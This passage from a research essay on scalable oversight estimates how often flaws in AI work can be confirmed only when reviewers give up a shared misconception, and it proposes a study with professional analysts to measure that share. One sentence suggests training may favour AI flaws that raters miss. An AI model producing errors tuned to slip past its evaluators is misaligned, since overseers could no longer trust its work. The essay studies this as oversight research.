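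However, errors in AI work are becoming less like slips. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on theoretical physics research, compares 209 pairs of AI answers to the same problems with and without tools. Tools cut calculation errors from 123 to 67, while conceptual errors went from 70 to 75, so conceptual errors rose from 36% to 53% of the two kinds combined. An evaluator would have to understand some physics to confirm a conceptual error, but might well not share the model's mistake and so have no belief to give up.

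### Reasons to expect a high share

Some researchers might start with the flaws that remain after checking. Reviewers catch slips easily, so most of the remaining flaws could be ones they miss because of their own beliefs.

The model shows how strong this effect could be. In it, 10 of 100 flaws contradict a belief that all the reviewers share. Reviewers see a critique of each flaw and confirm flaws at the medical students' rates, and the confirmed flaws are removed before the next review.

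| Reviews so far | Other flaws left | Flaws left that contradict the belief | Share that contradict the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 15% |
| 2 | 13.7 | 4.1 | 23% |
| 3 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 33% |

The share more than triples, although the number of such flaws falls by about three-quarters. At the rates for explained corrections in Rich and colleagues' first experiment, the share would rise only to 15%. Without any critique, the effect would be stronger, because reviewers with the misconception would have no reason to object to the filter. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers share the belief, since a single reviewer who knew about colliders could remove the flaw.

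There is little evidence that confirming a flaw means giving up a belief in practice. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the FrontierMath problems, and 42% still needed changes or removal. That looks like a case of experts holding mistaken beliefs, but flaws can also survive because nobody looks closely. Voevodsky describes a second paper, from the early 1990s, with a mistake in a key lemma. From 1993 onwards, several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work without noticing. He found the mistake in 1999 or 2000, while giving lectures at which the mathematician Pierre Deligne checked every step. He concluded that people hardly ever check a difficult technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. Deligne's careful checking revealed the mistake without anyone first having to be argued out of a belief.

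A second argument is that more capable AI will contradict experts more often, and be right. The physics results support the part about being right, since the experts' solutions were wrong every time Chandra and colleagues reversed a marking. But in those cases the experts could recompute a single answer, which is much easier than checking a general rule. Nobody has counted how often an AI correctly disputes a rule that experts rely on.

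Training could also raise the share, because it favours flaws that raters miss, including any hidden by a misconception the raters have in common. No one has measured this effect.

The evidence suggests that the share of flaws in fresh AI work that evaluators can confirm only by giving up a belief is more likely to be low than high, mainly because so many documented errors have simpler causes. The evidence is much less informative about work that has already passed several checks.

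### How to measure the share

Researchers could measure *q* directly by asking evaluators what they believe before showing them any critique. They could collect, for example, 40 flaws from real AI analyses of data, including some from work that human reviewers had already approved, and confirm each one with simulated data whose true answer is known, like the coin flips. This would avoid relying on experts who may share the misconception, which is important because an answer key as faulty as FrontierMath's first version could obscure the result.

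For each flaw, the researchers would write a question about the underlying idea, such as whether dropping records can create a link, without mentioning the analysis. Sixty professional analysts would answer the questions, choose a reason for each answer and rate their confidence. They would do this a few weeks before the review, with unrelated questions mixed in, so that the questions don't act as hints.

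Each analyst would then review ten of the analyses, each with a critique. Some critiques should be false, so that an analyst couldn't score perfectly by agreeing with everything. Analysts would count as confirming a flaw only if they accepted a correct critique and could predict how fixing the flaw would affect the result. A month later, they would review a new analysis with the same flaw and no critique, which would show whether they had changed the rule they use to judge analyses or only their verdict on the earlier one.

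This gives up to 600 pairs of an analyst and a flaw, and *q* is the share in which the analyst had been confidently wrong about the underlying idea. If *q* were 0.2, there would be about 120 such pairs, enough to estimate *b* to within about nine percentage points. The estimate would be somewhat less precise after accounting for the same people and flaws appearing repeatedly. It could still distinguish a gap like the medical students' (0.61 and 0.36) from no gap, but not one as small as Rich and colleagues' (0.75 and 0.71).

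Comparing new work with work that had passed review would test whether review misses the flaws that reviewers' beliefs hide. Repeating the study with newer AI models would test whether more capable models produce a larger share of flaws that people can confirm only by giving up a belief. The researchers could also randomly assign some analysts a critique with a coin-flip test and others a critique with only an explanation. A third group could see arguments on both sides. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, this improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, but not overall.

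An easier first step would be to sample a few hundred of the 7,570 CodeRabbit comments that developers dismissed as false alarms, and have independent engineers write a test for each alleged bug. If a test failed, the developer was wrong to dismiss the comment. The engineers could then ask that developer about the general idea behind the bug, to find out whether the mistake came from a misconception or from haste.
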